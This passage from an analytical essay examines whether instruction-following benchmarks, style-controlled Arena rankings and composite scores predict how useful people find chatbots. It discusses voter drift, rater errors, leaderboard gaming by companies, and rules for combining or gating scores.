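BothBad is 1 if the voter chose "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The term α varies by pair and accounts for how good the two models are, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change from month to month. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

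The rise was still 1.63 points a month after adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 points among easy, single-message prompts in English, so harder questions alone don't explain it. It was 1.16 points among models whose answers stayed about the same length, which makes it less likely that a company had changed how it ran a supposedly fixed model, for example by giving it new standing instructions. Changes to the website didn't account for the trend either.

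The voters themselves seem to have changed. When the study compared returning voters with their own earlier votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers' first votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. The log doesn't contain the text of the prompts, so an unmeasured change in what people asked could also explain the rise, but it would have to affect all of these comparisons.

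The order of the models was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair won about 66.5% of decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. (The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, when the site had few votes on a small set of models.)

A simple model of a vote shows how this can happen. Let *q* be the quality a voter sees in each answer, and *r* the lowest quality the voter will accept. The vote is "both are bad" when

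$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Suppose a voter rates one answer 6 for quality and the other 5. If their threshold for an acceptable answer is 4, they vote for the first. If better chatbots raise the voter's threshold to 7, they reject both answers, though they still think the first is better. Each rejection removes a decisive vote, so the ranking could shift if higher standards affect one kind of comparison more than another. That apparently didn't happen in 2024.

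The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet 20.6% of votes across the whole site that month were "both are bad", compared with 19.4% at the start. A developer who compared compliance scores with satisfaction over those 15 months could have found no relationship, even if users preferred each new model to the last.

Keeping some unchanged models in the comparison helps, as RSI Arena did with NVIDIA's chatbot. When the study used other pairs to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it from each model's results, the average rise shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The votes can't show whether people had raised their standards or learned to notice more flaws. They also stop in August 2024, so the same rate may no longer apply.

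### Rating the description

Expectations can also differ between two people who use the same model on the same day. Morabito and colleagues recruited 162 people and gave each of them one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Before starting, participants saw a page that named a model and gave scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they would use. Another third read about a worse model from the same company, and the rest read about a better one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

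Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks: reproducing a picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and making up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. GPT-5 graded the results. Before and after the session, participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on one scale and its intelligence on another. After each task, they also reported whether the model had met their expectations.

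Before using the model, people who had seen an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen an understated one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. Better models produced better work, but the description made no significant difference to quality.

The table shows what predicted how much a person's opinion changed during the session. The effects are standardized, so 0.47 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor goes with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in the rating.

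| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Graded quality of the work | -0.01 | 0.11 |
| Model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality differs significantly from zero. GPT-5's grades correlated only weakly with human raters' grades (0.30), so measurement error could hide part of a real effect. But even if the grades' reliability was as low as 0.3, correcting for that error would raise the figure of 0.11 only to 0.20, less than half the effect of met expectations.

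The strong effect of met expectations is partly unsurprising because the same people reported both measures in the same session, and someone who enjoyed the session may have given high marks throughout. The tasks were also creative, and people may find it hard to tell a good creative result from a mediocre one. By contrast, a program that fails to run would probably lower anyone's opinion of the model.

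Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because votes on Chatbot Arena are blind, though some voters may recognize a model from its style. The finding applies more directly to surveys such as the one by Awan and colleagues, in which everyone knew which assistant they were rating. Part of the gap between Claude and Llama in that survey could reflect what people had heard about the two assistants.

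### What style control removes

Hiding the names doesn't hide the length and layout of an answer. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to separate these from content. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b - a - \gamma z}}$$

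Here *a* and *b* are the models' strengths as before, *z* is a rescaled version of the difference in length divided by the total length, and γ is the effect of length on votes. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens is 2% of the combined length for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% for answers of 20 and 40. The full method adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. It estimates all the strengths and effects together from the votes, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

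Length had by far the largest effect, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of the time. Some models changed rank substantially, with GPT-4o mini falling from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini falling from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rising from 16th to 10th.

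As with the RSI Arena ratings, the adjustment can't separate useful detail from filler. If voters cared only about completeness, γ would still be positive, and the adjustment would penalize models for being thorough. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. It planned randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

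Results from other sites suggest that length is at least partly a sign of usefulness. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found a length effect of 0.334 across all questions but only 0.156 for simple factual ones, where there is less to explain. The effect would probably vary less between questions if voters merely mistook length for quality. On *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers about scientific literature, the effect was 0.141.

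Style control can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the features in its formula. The site later added a version that covers emojis and positive tone, but Arena, the company that now runs the site, warns that a positive tone may be associated with better answers. It makes sense to check a benchmark against both the ordinary ranking, which includes every effect of style, and the adjusted one, which removes the effects it measures. For IFEval, which ranking was used made little difference across the 23 models in the earlier comparison.

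### Errors that raters don't notice

Adjusting for length doesn't help when voters can't tell that an answer is wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of paid raters score answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

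The researchers then varied the tone of the answers with hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the normal tone, but the researchers found fewer. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall score, although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

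The models in that study are now very old, but newer work has similar findings. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 conversations that found 12 answers with factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes.

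Voters may reward citations without reading them. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare the claims in about 800 conversations with the web pages that the answers cited. The estimated effect on votes was almost the same for citations that supported their claims (0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

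Some users are more careful. Voters on *SciArena* preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions penalized citations that didn't match the list of references. Knowing the subject can also help users catch errors. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. How well a vote reflects correctness therefore depends on who is voting and what they asked.

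Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, is much more critical of Chatbot Arena. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter chose an answer that wrongly equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. That vote was a clear mistake, but 52% seems too high to be a typical error rate, because the graduate students who checked votes for Chiang and colleagues agreed with the voters far more often. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to criticize a free alternative.

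### Can companies game the votes?

Once a ranking matters to companies, they have a reason to optimize for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few large companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested at least 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Some of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

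Arena replied that the scores of the identical models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best score. The main disagreement is about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

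Arena's figure is more plausible for versions of equal quality. We calculate that if 50 identical models each received 3,000 votes, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high. A gain of 100 points would require versions that differ in how much voters like them.

Optimizing a model for users' votes can also be a problem if other users don't get the model that voters liked. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had optimized a version of Llama 4 specifically for the leaderboard, where the ordinary version did significantly worse. Developers create the same problem when they train a model to pass constraint checks, but in Llama 4's case the target was a human voter.

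Companies whose models appear in more Chatbot Arena comparisons also collect more data about what visitors ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. In the paper's experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that an LLM judge scores Arena-Hard, so this isn't direct evidence about human votes.

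The critics want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena rejected the charge of favoritism and said any developer may test several versions if there is capacity. But it promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Close rankings are also fragile. MIT News reported in February 2026 that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model comes first.

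### Who decides what is useful?

One response is that perceived usefulness is still the right target, because the user decides what helps. Miroyan and colleagues make part of this case, arguing that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intention behind it. An expert who marks down a short reply can't know whether the user was in a hurry. Many requests also have no correct answer to check against. Most of the 50 conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* concerned things like recipes, places to visit and emotional questions. If a user finds a reply to an emotional question comforting, no one else is better placed to judge it.

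The opposing view is that users' opinions need checking against the facts, because people can't always tell when an answer is wrong. Two of the errors in those conversations concerned health. One answer understated how often women in the United States die from pregnancy, and the other gave a wrong source for a daily sugar limit. A user could rate either answer highly without knowing it was wrong.

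The second view is stronger wherever an answer makes factual claims, and it doesn't require overruling what users want. Someone who asks whether two cake pans are the same size wants a correct answer, and would presumably take back their vote for a wrong one after the batter overflowed, because the vote was a mistake by their own standard. A preference for a warmer tone or a shorter explanation isn't a mistake in this sense, so there is no reason to treat a benchmark as right when it disagrees with the user about those.

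A compliance score can therefore differ from users' votes for good reasons as well as bad ones. Some of the agreement between IFEval and voters could also come from missing the same errors, since both can reward a confident wrong answer. To test this, researchers could ask people to vote, show them a fact-check of both answers, and let them vote again. If IFEval matched the first votes better than the second, it would be predicting what people like before they know the facts.

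## Do tests that combine several abilities predict usefulness better?

Combining tests of different abilities seems to help a little. The best combination of IFEval with another test matches Chatbot Arena's ranking somewhat more closely than IFEval does alone, but some combinations match it less closely. Most of the evidence is about which answers people prefer, so we can learn little from it about whether those answers were right.

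Researchers test combined abilities by merging scores from separate tests into one number, writing tasks that need several abilities at once, or grading whole answers to real users' questions. Merging takes the least work because the test results often exist already, but a model may do well on each test and still fail a request that needs all the abilities at once. Grading whole answers comes closest to what a user does, but it usually depends on an LLM judge.

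### Averaging the ranks of two tests

A plain average of raw scores gives more weight to tests whose scores are more spread out. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that leading models' scores mostly fall between 50% and 80% on the science test GPQA but range from 40% to 99% on the programming test HumanEval. HumanEval would therefore count for more in an average of the two. Averaging the models' ranks avoids this but discards the size of the gaps between their scores.

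Liu and colleagues ranked their 23 models on IFEval under loose checking and on a second test, averaged each model's two ranks, and compared the result with the style-controlled Arena ranking. IFEval alone had a correlation of 0.919 with the Arena ranking.

| Second test | Alone | Averaged with IFEval | Change from IFEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.911 | 0.958 | +0.039 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 | +0.027 |
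| AlignEval, with Claude's verdicts as the key | 0.885 | 0.946 | +0.027 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 0.746 | 0.925 | +0.006 |
| HelpSteer3 (agreement with human verdicts) | 0.813 | 0.904 | -0.015 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.900 | -0.019 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.891 | -0.028 |

Nearly all of the rise from 0.746 to 0.925 for length-adjusted AlpacaEval comes from IFEval. Adding AlpacaEval to the IFEval scores would gain only 0.006, and adding MixEval, the test of knowledge and reasoning, would make the prediction slightly worse. With 23 models, a rough 95% interval around IFEval's 0.919 runs from about 0.8 to 0.97, which includes every combined figure in the table.

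A formula explains why some partners help and others don't. If two tests correlate with the votes at *r*₁ and *r*₂, and with each other at *r*₁₂, the average of the two (on the same scale) correlates with the votes at

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2(1 + r_{12})}}$$

Averaging two tests works best when each is accurate by itself and their errors fall on different models. For example, if two tests each correlate at 0.90 with usefulness and at 0.85 with each other, their average correlates at 0.94 with usefulness, because some of their errors cancel. If they correlated at 0.95 with each other, the average would reach only 0.91. If one test correlates at 0.92 with usefulness, the other at 0.76, and the two at 0.8 with each other, the average falls to 0.89, below the better test alone.

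AlignEval was designed to be used with IFEval. It shows a model 2,671 pairs of answers and counts how often the model picks the same winner as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Liu and colleagues compare this to planning, since the model must know what a good answer looks like, and IFEval to execution. Together, the two tests do as well as Arena-Hard combined with IFEval, and they don't need a judge to grade each new model. Using both also makes cheating harder. A developer could train a model to judge well without improving its answers, but that wouldn't raise its IFEval score.

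Buyers have more use for knowing whether combining tests helps among the best models, where IFEval's correlation fell to 0.41. We repeated the averaging and looked only at the ten models that voters ranked highest. (On all 23 models, our calculation for GPT-4o as judge reproduces the published 0.958.) The combination's correlation is 0.71 with GPT-4o as judge, about 0.64 with AlignEval, about 0.41 with Arena-Hard, and 0.38 with length-adjusted AlpacaEval. The 0.71 is encouraging, but it is the best of four attempts on ten models, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.94.

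### Estimating the votes from multiple-choice tests

*Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines many more tests. The researchers developed the method at Google for teams that wanted a quick, private substitute for Arena ratings while still changing a model. It produces one number for quality, called "Goodness", and one for speed.

They describe the data as coming from 23 benchmarks, but their diagram of the score has 14 components. Six test factual knowledge, six test social bias, and two test college mathematics and computer science. For each component, the method uses the number of right and wrong answers to estimate a range of plausible success rates. It then simulates answers from each component, pools them within the three groups, and pools the groups. The groups have equal weight, so social bias counts as much as mathematics and computer science combined.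 Components also have equal weight within their group, so the score is close to an average of the three group averages, with a margin of error.

The merged score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with Arena ratings, compared with 0.77 for the knowledge test MMLU. Spangher and colleagues tried several ways of merging and kept the one that best matched Arena ratings, so the 0.92 is partly a result of that choice. They report no test of the chosen method on models they hadn't used to choose it.

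They evaluated 14 models, but their p-values imply that the correlations use fewer. The p-value for the 0.92 correlation, 0.0004, fits about nine models, and the one for MMLU fits about twelve. The two correlations may therefore cover different models, and with so few, the difference between them could easily be chance.

Most of the questions are multiple choice, and none of the 14 tests requires models to write an email, a plan or an explanation. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that this is an odd way to estimate how people rate chatbots, but say the strong correlation makes up for it. It only partly does, because general ability can produce a high correlation across models as different as Gemma 2 9B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even if the tests don't measure what voters look for.

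### Average, minimum or product?

The method of combining scores matters most when a model is strong in one ability and weak in another. Suppose model C scores 95% on compliance and 55% on correctness, and model D scores 74% on both.

| Rule | Model C (95 and 55) | Model D (74 and 74) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 74 | C |
| Geometric mean | 72.3 | 74 | D |
| Product | 0.52 | 0.55 | D |
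| Minimum | 55 | 74 | D |

With an average, each extra point of compliance makes up for a missing point of correctness. The minimum prevents this, but it depends only on the lowest score, so improving another ability doesn't raise it. Model C's minimum would also stay at 55 if its compliance fell to 60%. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-made long videos, uses the geometric mean as a compromise. Three scores of 0.6 have the same average as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but the geometric mean is 0.600 for the first set and 0.335 for the second.

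If compliance and correctness were independent, the product of their scores would equal joint success, the share of answers that are both correct and compliant. But they may not be independent, so model C's true joint success could be from 50% to 55%, and model D's from 48% to 74%. D probably leads, but the separate scores aren't enough to be sure. Grading the same answers for both compliance and correctness would measure joint success directly, without a rule for merging the scores.

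The rule for combining scores usually makes little difference to how real models rank. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, compared four rules on 26 models. Its usual ranking uses the harmonic mean, which gives weak scores somewhat more weight than the average or the geometric mean does. The rankings from those two rules had a rank correlation of at least 0.995 with the usual ranking. The ranking from the minimum differed most, with a correlation of 0.945 for documents of 128,000 tokens.

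The same holds for predicting users' votes. We ranked Liu and colleagues' 23 models by the average of their IFEval and MixEval ranks, and then by the worse of the two. The correlations with the Arena were 0.88 and 0.86, both below the 0.90 for the same IFEval scores alone. Models as lopsided as C are apparently rare in that group, but training on constraint checks can produce them, so the rule could matter more for a developer comparing versions of one model.

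### Tasks that need two abilities at once

Merging separate scores for two abilities assumes that they predict how well a model handles a request that needs both. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Law of the Weakest Link* with 100 prompts for each of seven abilities, including reasoning, coding, image recognition and Spanish, and 100 for each of seven pairs, such as reasoning about an image. They chose pairs that often occur together in real users' requests. GPT-4o graded the answers of 17 models, using three expert-scored answers as a guide.

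In 58 cases, a model's scores on two separate abilities differed by more than 3 points on a 100-point scale. In 38 of these, the model scored lower on tasks that needed both abilities than on either ability alone. In the other 20, its combined score fell between the two but closer to the lower one. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 56.8 on reasoning and 51.0 on image recognition, but 49.9 on tasks that needed both, compared with the 53.9 that averaging the separate scores would have predicted.

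Ordinary probability can explain why a model scores lower on combined tasks than on either ability alone. If a model gets one part of a task right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and its errors are independent, it will get both right only 56% of the time. The combined prompts may also have been harder, although their writers aimed for the same mix of difficulty.

The Spanish prompts partly address this, because the Spanish reasoning prompts are translations of the English ones. Claude 3 Haiku scored 68.0 on ordinary Spanish tasks, 56.8 on reasoning in English and 57.8 on reasoning in Spanish, so its combined score was again close to the score for its weaker ability. But the test's design almost guarantees that result, since good Spanish can't make a logic problem easier.

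Zhong and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they wrote standing instructions meant to improve one ability at a time. Instructions for images raised Claude 3 Haiku's image score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, and its score on the combined tasks rose by 4.6. Instructions for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points and lowered its image score by 1.0, and the combined score fell by 3.5. When one ability rose and the other fell, the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability in about 90% of cases, but there were only ten such cases, from two models. Each score is based on 100 prompts, so changes of 3 or 4 points may be partly noise. Zhong and colleagues also used the benchmark's own results to develop the instructions.

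All these models date from 2024, but newer work finds related problems. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tested models that handle images and video by giving them the correct answers to a task's earlier steps. Accuracy on the most demanding reasoning tasks rose from 41% to 72%, so errors in earlier steps had caused more than half of the failures. For questions about space and time, however, more than 70% of the failures remained even with correct earlier steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that agents often satisfy most of the individual constraints on a plan but fail the plan as a whole.

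This is good reason to expect that a test of combined tasks would reveal failures that separate tests miss. But Zhong and colleagues didn't compare their results with users' votes, so we can't tell whether such a test would also rank models more as users do. Their experts' scores show only how well the judge works, and the judge agreed moderately with the experts, with a correlation of about 0.70 for single answers. Their seven abilities also didn't include compliance. The science tests *SciMIF* and *SciIF* do combine compliance with correctness, but their evidence is about correctness rather than user satisfaction.

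### Grading whole answers to real questions

WildBench, the test that came closest to voters' preferences in RSI Arena, grades whole answers. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) selected its 1,024 requests from more than a million logged conversations. They dropped requests that three models all rated easy, kept the natural mix of subjects, and had people review the result. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus then wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each request.

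One user wanted a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on how the G20 summit affects the world economy, with plenty of data and some references to ancient India. The checklist covers the length, style, data, Indian references and structure. An LLM judge reads the checklist, lists the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and gives a mark from 1 to 10, so compliance, content and clarity all affect a single mark. The checklist covers whether the essay includes factual data but not whether the data are true, though the marking guide places answers with factual errors at 5 or 6.

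WildBench can also compare a model's answers with those of three fixed models, one strong, one middling and one weak. A model gains a full point for a much better answer and half a point for a slightly better one, and loses the same amounts for worse ones.

Lin and colleagues compared WildBench's results with votes on hard English prompts in Chatbot Arena. They emphasize correlations of 0.95 for the marks and 0.98 for the comparisons, but those cover only six leading models. On all 14 models with complete data, the marks had a rank correlation of 0.943, slightly below Arena-Hard's 0.965, and the comparisons reached 0.978. Removing the checklists lowered the Pearson correlation for the marks from 0.925 to 0.905, a difference that means little with 14 models. WildBench's results match the votes well, but this may not be because of the checklists.

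*A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes URS, an older benchmark built around what users were trying to do. In 23 countries, 712 participants contributed 1,846 recent conversations with chatbots and labeled each with a purpose, such as getting a fact, solving a professional problem, asking for advice or passing the time. GPT-4 then graded ten models' answers on five criteria chosen for each conversation's purpose, using a reference answer worth 8 out of 10 for comparison.

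The benchmark's best-known result is a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and users' satisfaction, but this was calculated across six purposes for using chatbots, not across ten models. People were more satisfied with chatbots for factual questions than for leisure, and the models' average scores followed the same pattern. A benchmark could match that pattern and still rank the models in the wrong order. A separate check across models gave a correlation of 0.94, but it used 400 comparisons, or about 80 per model, by five annotators who hadn't asked the questions themselves.

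*OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing perceived usefulness directly. Its 1,267 questions are in Chinese, and most come from popular websites and apps. Every answer gets three basic scores, for factuality, completeness and relevance. Depending on the user's purpose, it also gets some of four advanced scores, for richness, practicality, insight and inspiration. To score factuality, a model extracts claims from the answer, searches the web for each one and judges whether the results support it. For simpler factual questions, a checklist of known facts counts for 70% of the factuality score. An answer's overall score is the geometric mean of its basic and advanced results, so a high insight score can't fully make up for wrong or missing content.

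More than 100 users then saw pairs of anonymous answers and chose the more useful one. The researchers took the majority's choice for each question and treated score differences of up to 4 points as ties. Kendall's tau between the users' choices and the benchmark results was 0.78 for DeepSeek against Kimi and 0.81 for DeepSeek against Perplexity. This agreement is strong, and it tests the most demanding meaning of "predicts" because it concerns individual answers rather than rankings.

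But this evidence covers only two pairs of apps, and both include DeepSeek. DeepSeek's answers were much longer than Kimi's or Perplexity's and scored higher overall, but lower on factuality. Wang, Jiang and colleagues don't report how well answer length alone would have predicted the choices. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the seven separate scores add to the prediction.

### Objections to a single score

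A combined score can hide what went wrong. Zhou and Shbita tested prompts for drawing diagrams, using a combined score that weighted every criterion equally and averaged two judges' scores. When they added examples to the prompt, the logic score of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B rose from 58.9 to 73.9, but its combined score fell. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Zhou and Shbita suggest that the diagrams became more logical but less complete. A developer who knew that could try to restore the missing parts.

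Defenders of combined scores usually argue that some decisions need one number. Spangher and colleagues say that managers choosing where to invest want a single figure, and that teams need a quick warning if training has damaged a model's general ability. Both points are fair, but a benchmark can report a total and still publish its component scores, as *SlopBench* (2026) does for repetitive AI writing.

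A formula fitted to past votes also may not work on future models. With a separate weight for each of 14 tests, a statistician could match the ratings of 14 models perfectly even if the test scores were random numbers. Spangher and colleagues chose between a few rules rather than fitting weights, so their risk is smaller. Equal weights, as in Liu and colleagues' rank averages, reduce the risk further, though someone still has to choose which tests to average.

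Correlations can also weaken without any fitting. Using votes from May 2024, Lin and colleagues found a rank correlation with the Arena of 0.965 for Arena-Hard and 0.924 for length-adjusted AlpacaEval. A year later, Liu and colleagues found 0.905 and 0.746. The two studies used different models and different versions of the Arena ranking, so time may not be the cause, but buyers also face changing models and rankings. The best safeguard is to choose the formula first and then test it on models released afterward. Even a formula that passes would predict only the average voter's preferences. Gârbacea and colleagues point out that combining everybody's votes assumes that people want the same things.

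LLM judges may also agree with voters because both rate long answers higher. Among the seven apps that OmniBench tested with reasoning and web search on, we calculate that overall score has a rank correlation of 0.82 with answer length and -0.64 with factuality. Factuality has very little influence on the order because the overall score is a plain average of the seven metrics, and the apps differ by up to 43 points on insight but by less than 8 on factuality.

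Length doesn't explain everything, however. Among the 14 models in the WildBench comparison, length correlated far less with the votes than any of the benchmarks did, with a rank correlation of only 0.38. WildBench ranked Llama 2 70B 33rd of 40 and Llama 3 70B 5th, although their answers were nearly the same length.

WildBench also has a length penalty, which turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. Lin and colleagues recommend 500 characters because that setting matched the votes best. This fits the scores to voters' length preferences, which makes sense for predicting votes, but a reader who prefers short answers can choose a lower limit.

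### An index or a profile with a gate

Changing the weights can't guarantee that an index will catch a serious weakness. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof, which works like this for correctness. Let correctness have weight *w* in an average where all the weights add up to 1. A model that is perfect at everything else but never correct scores

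$$S = 1 - w$$

and beats any model that scores less than 1 - *w* on everything, correctness included. With a weight of 0.5, the model that is never correct beats one that scores 49% throughout. Raising the weight to 0.8 helps, but it still beats one that scores 19% throughout. The conclusion in that paper is that a combined score may rank systems only after they have met a minimum standard on whatever is critical.

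For a chatbot, that would mean reporting correctness, compliance, joint success and users' preferences side by side, and first excluding any model below a minimum correctness score. A 70% minimum would exclude model C from the earlier example, which scored 55%, but keep model D. Buyers could then rank the remaining models by whatever matters to them.

On OmniBench, a minimum factuality score of 70 would exclude the three apps with the highest overall scores (DeepSeek, Doubao and Yuanbao), along with OpenAI's. Gemini, Kimi and Perplexity would remain. All seven would pass a minimum of 65. Doubao and OpenAI's app would miss the higher minimum by less than half a point, which could well be noise. Even on a simple test of 500 right-or-wrong questions, the margin of error near 70% is about 4 points either way. Any minimum therefore needs a justification and a rule for borderline scores. It also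 has to depend on the use, because a minimum that suits medical advice would be inappropriate for writing poems.

A gate might even lower the correlation with users' votes. It could remove DeepSeek, for example, whose answers users probably found more useful than Kimi's and Perplexity's. A single index tuned to votes is better for predicting which chatbot people will like. But someone who has to act on the answers should accept the lower correlation, because users can vote for answers that are wrong.
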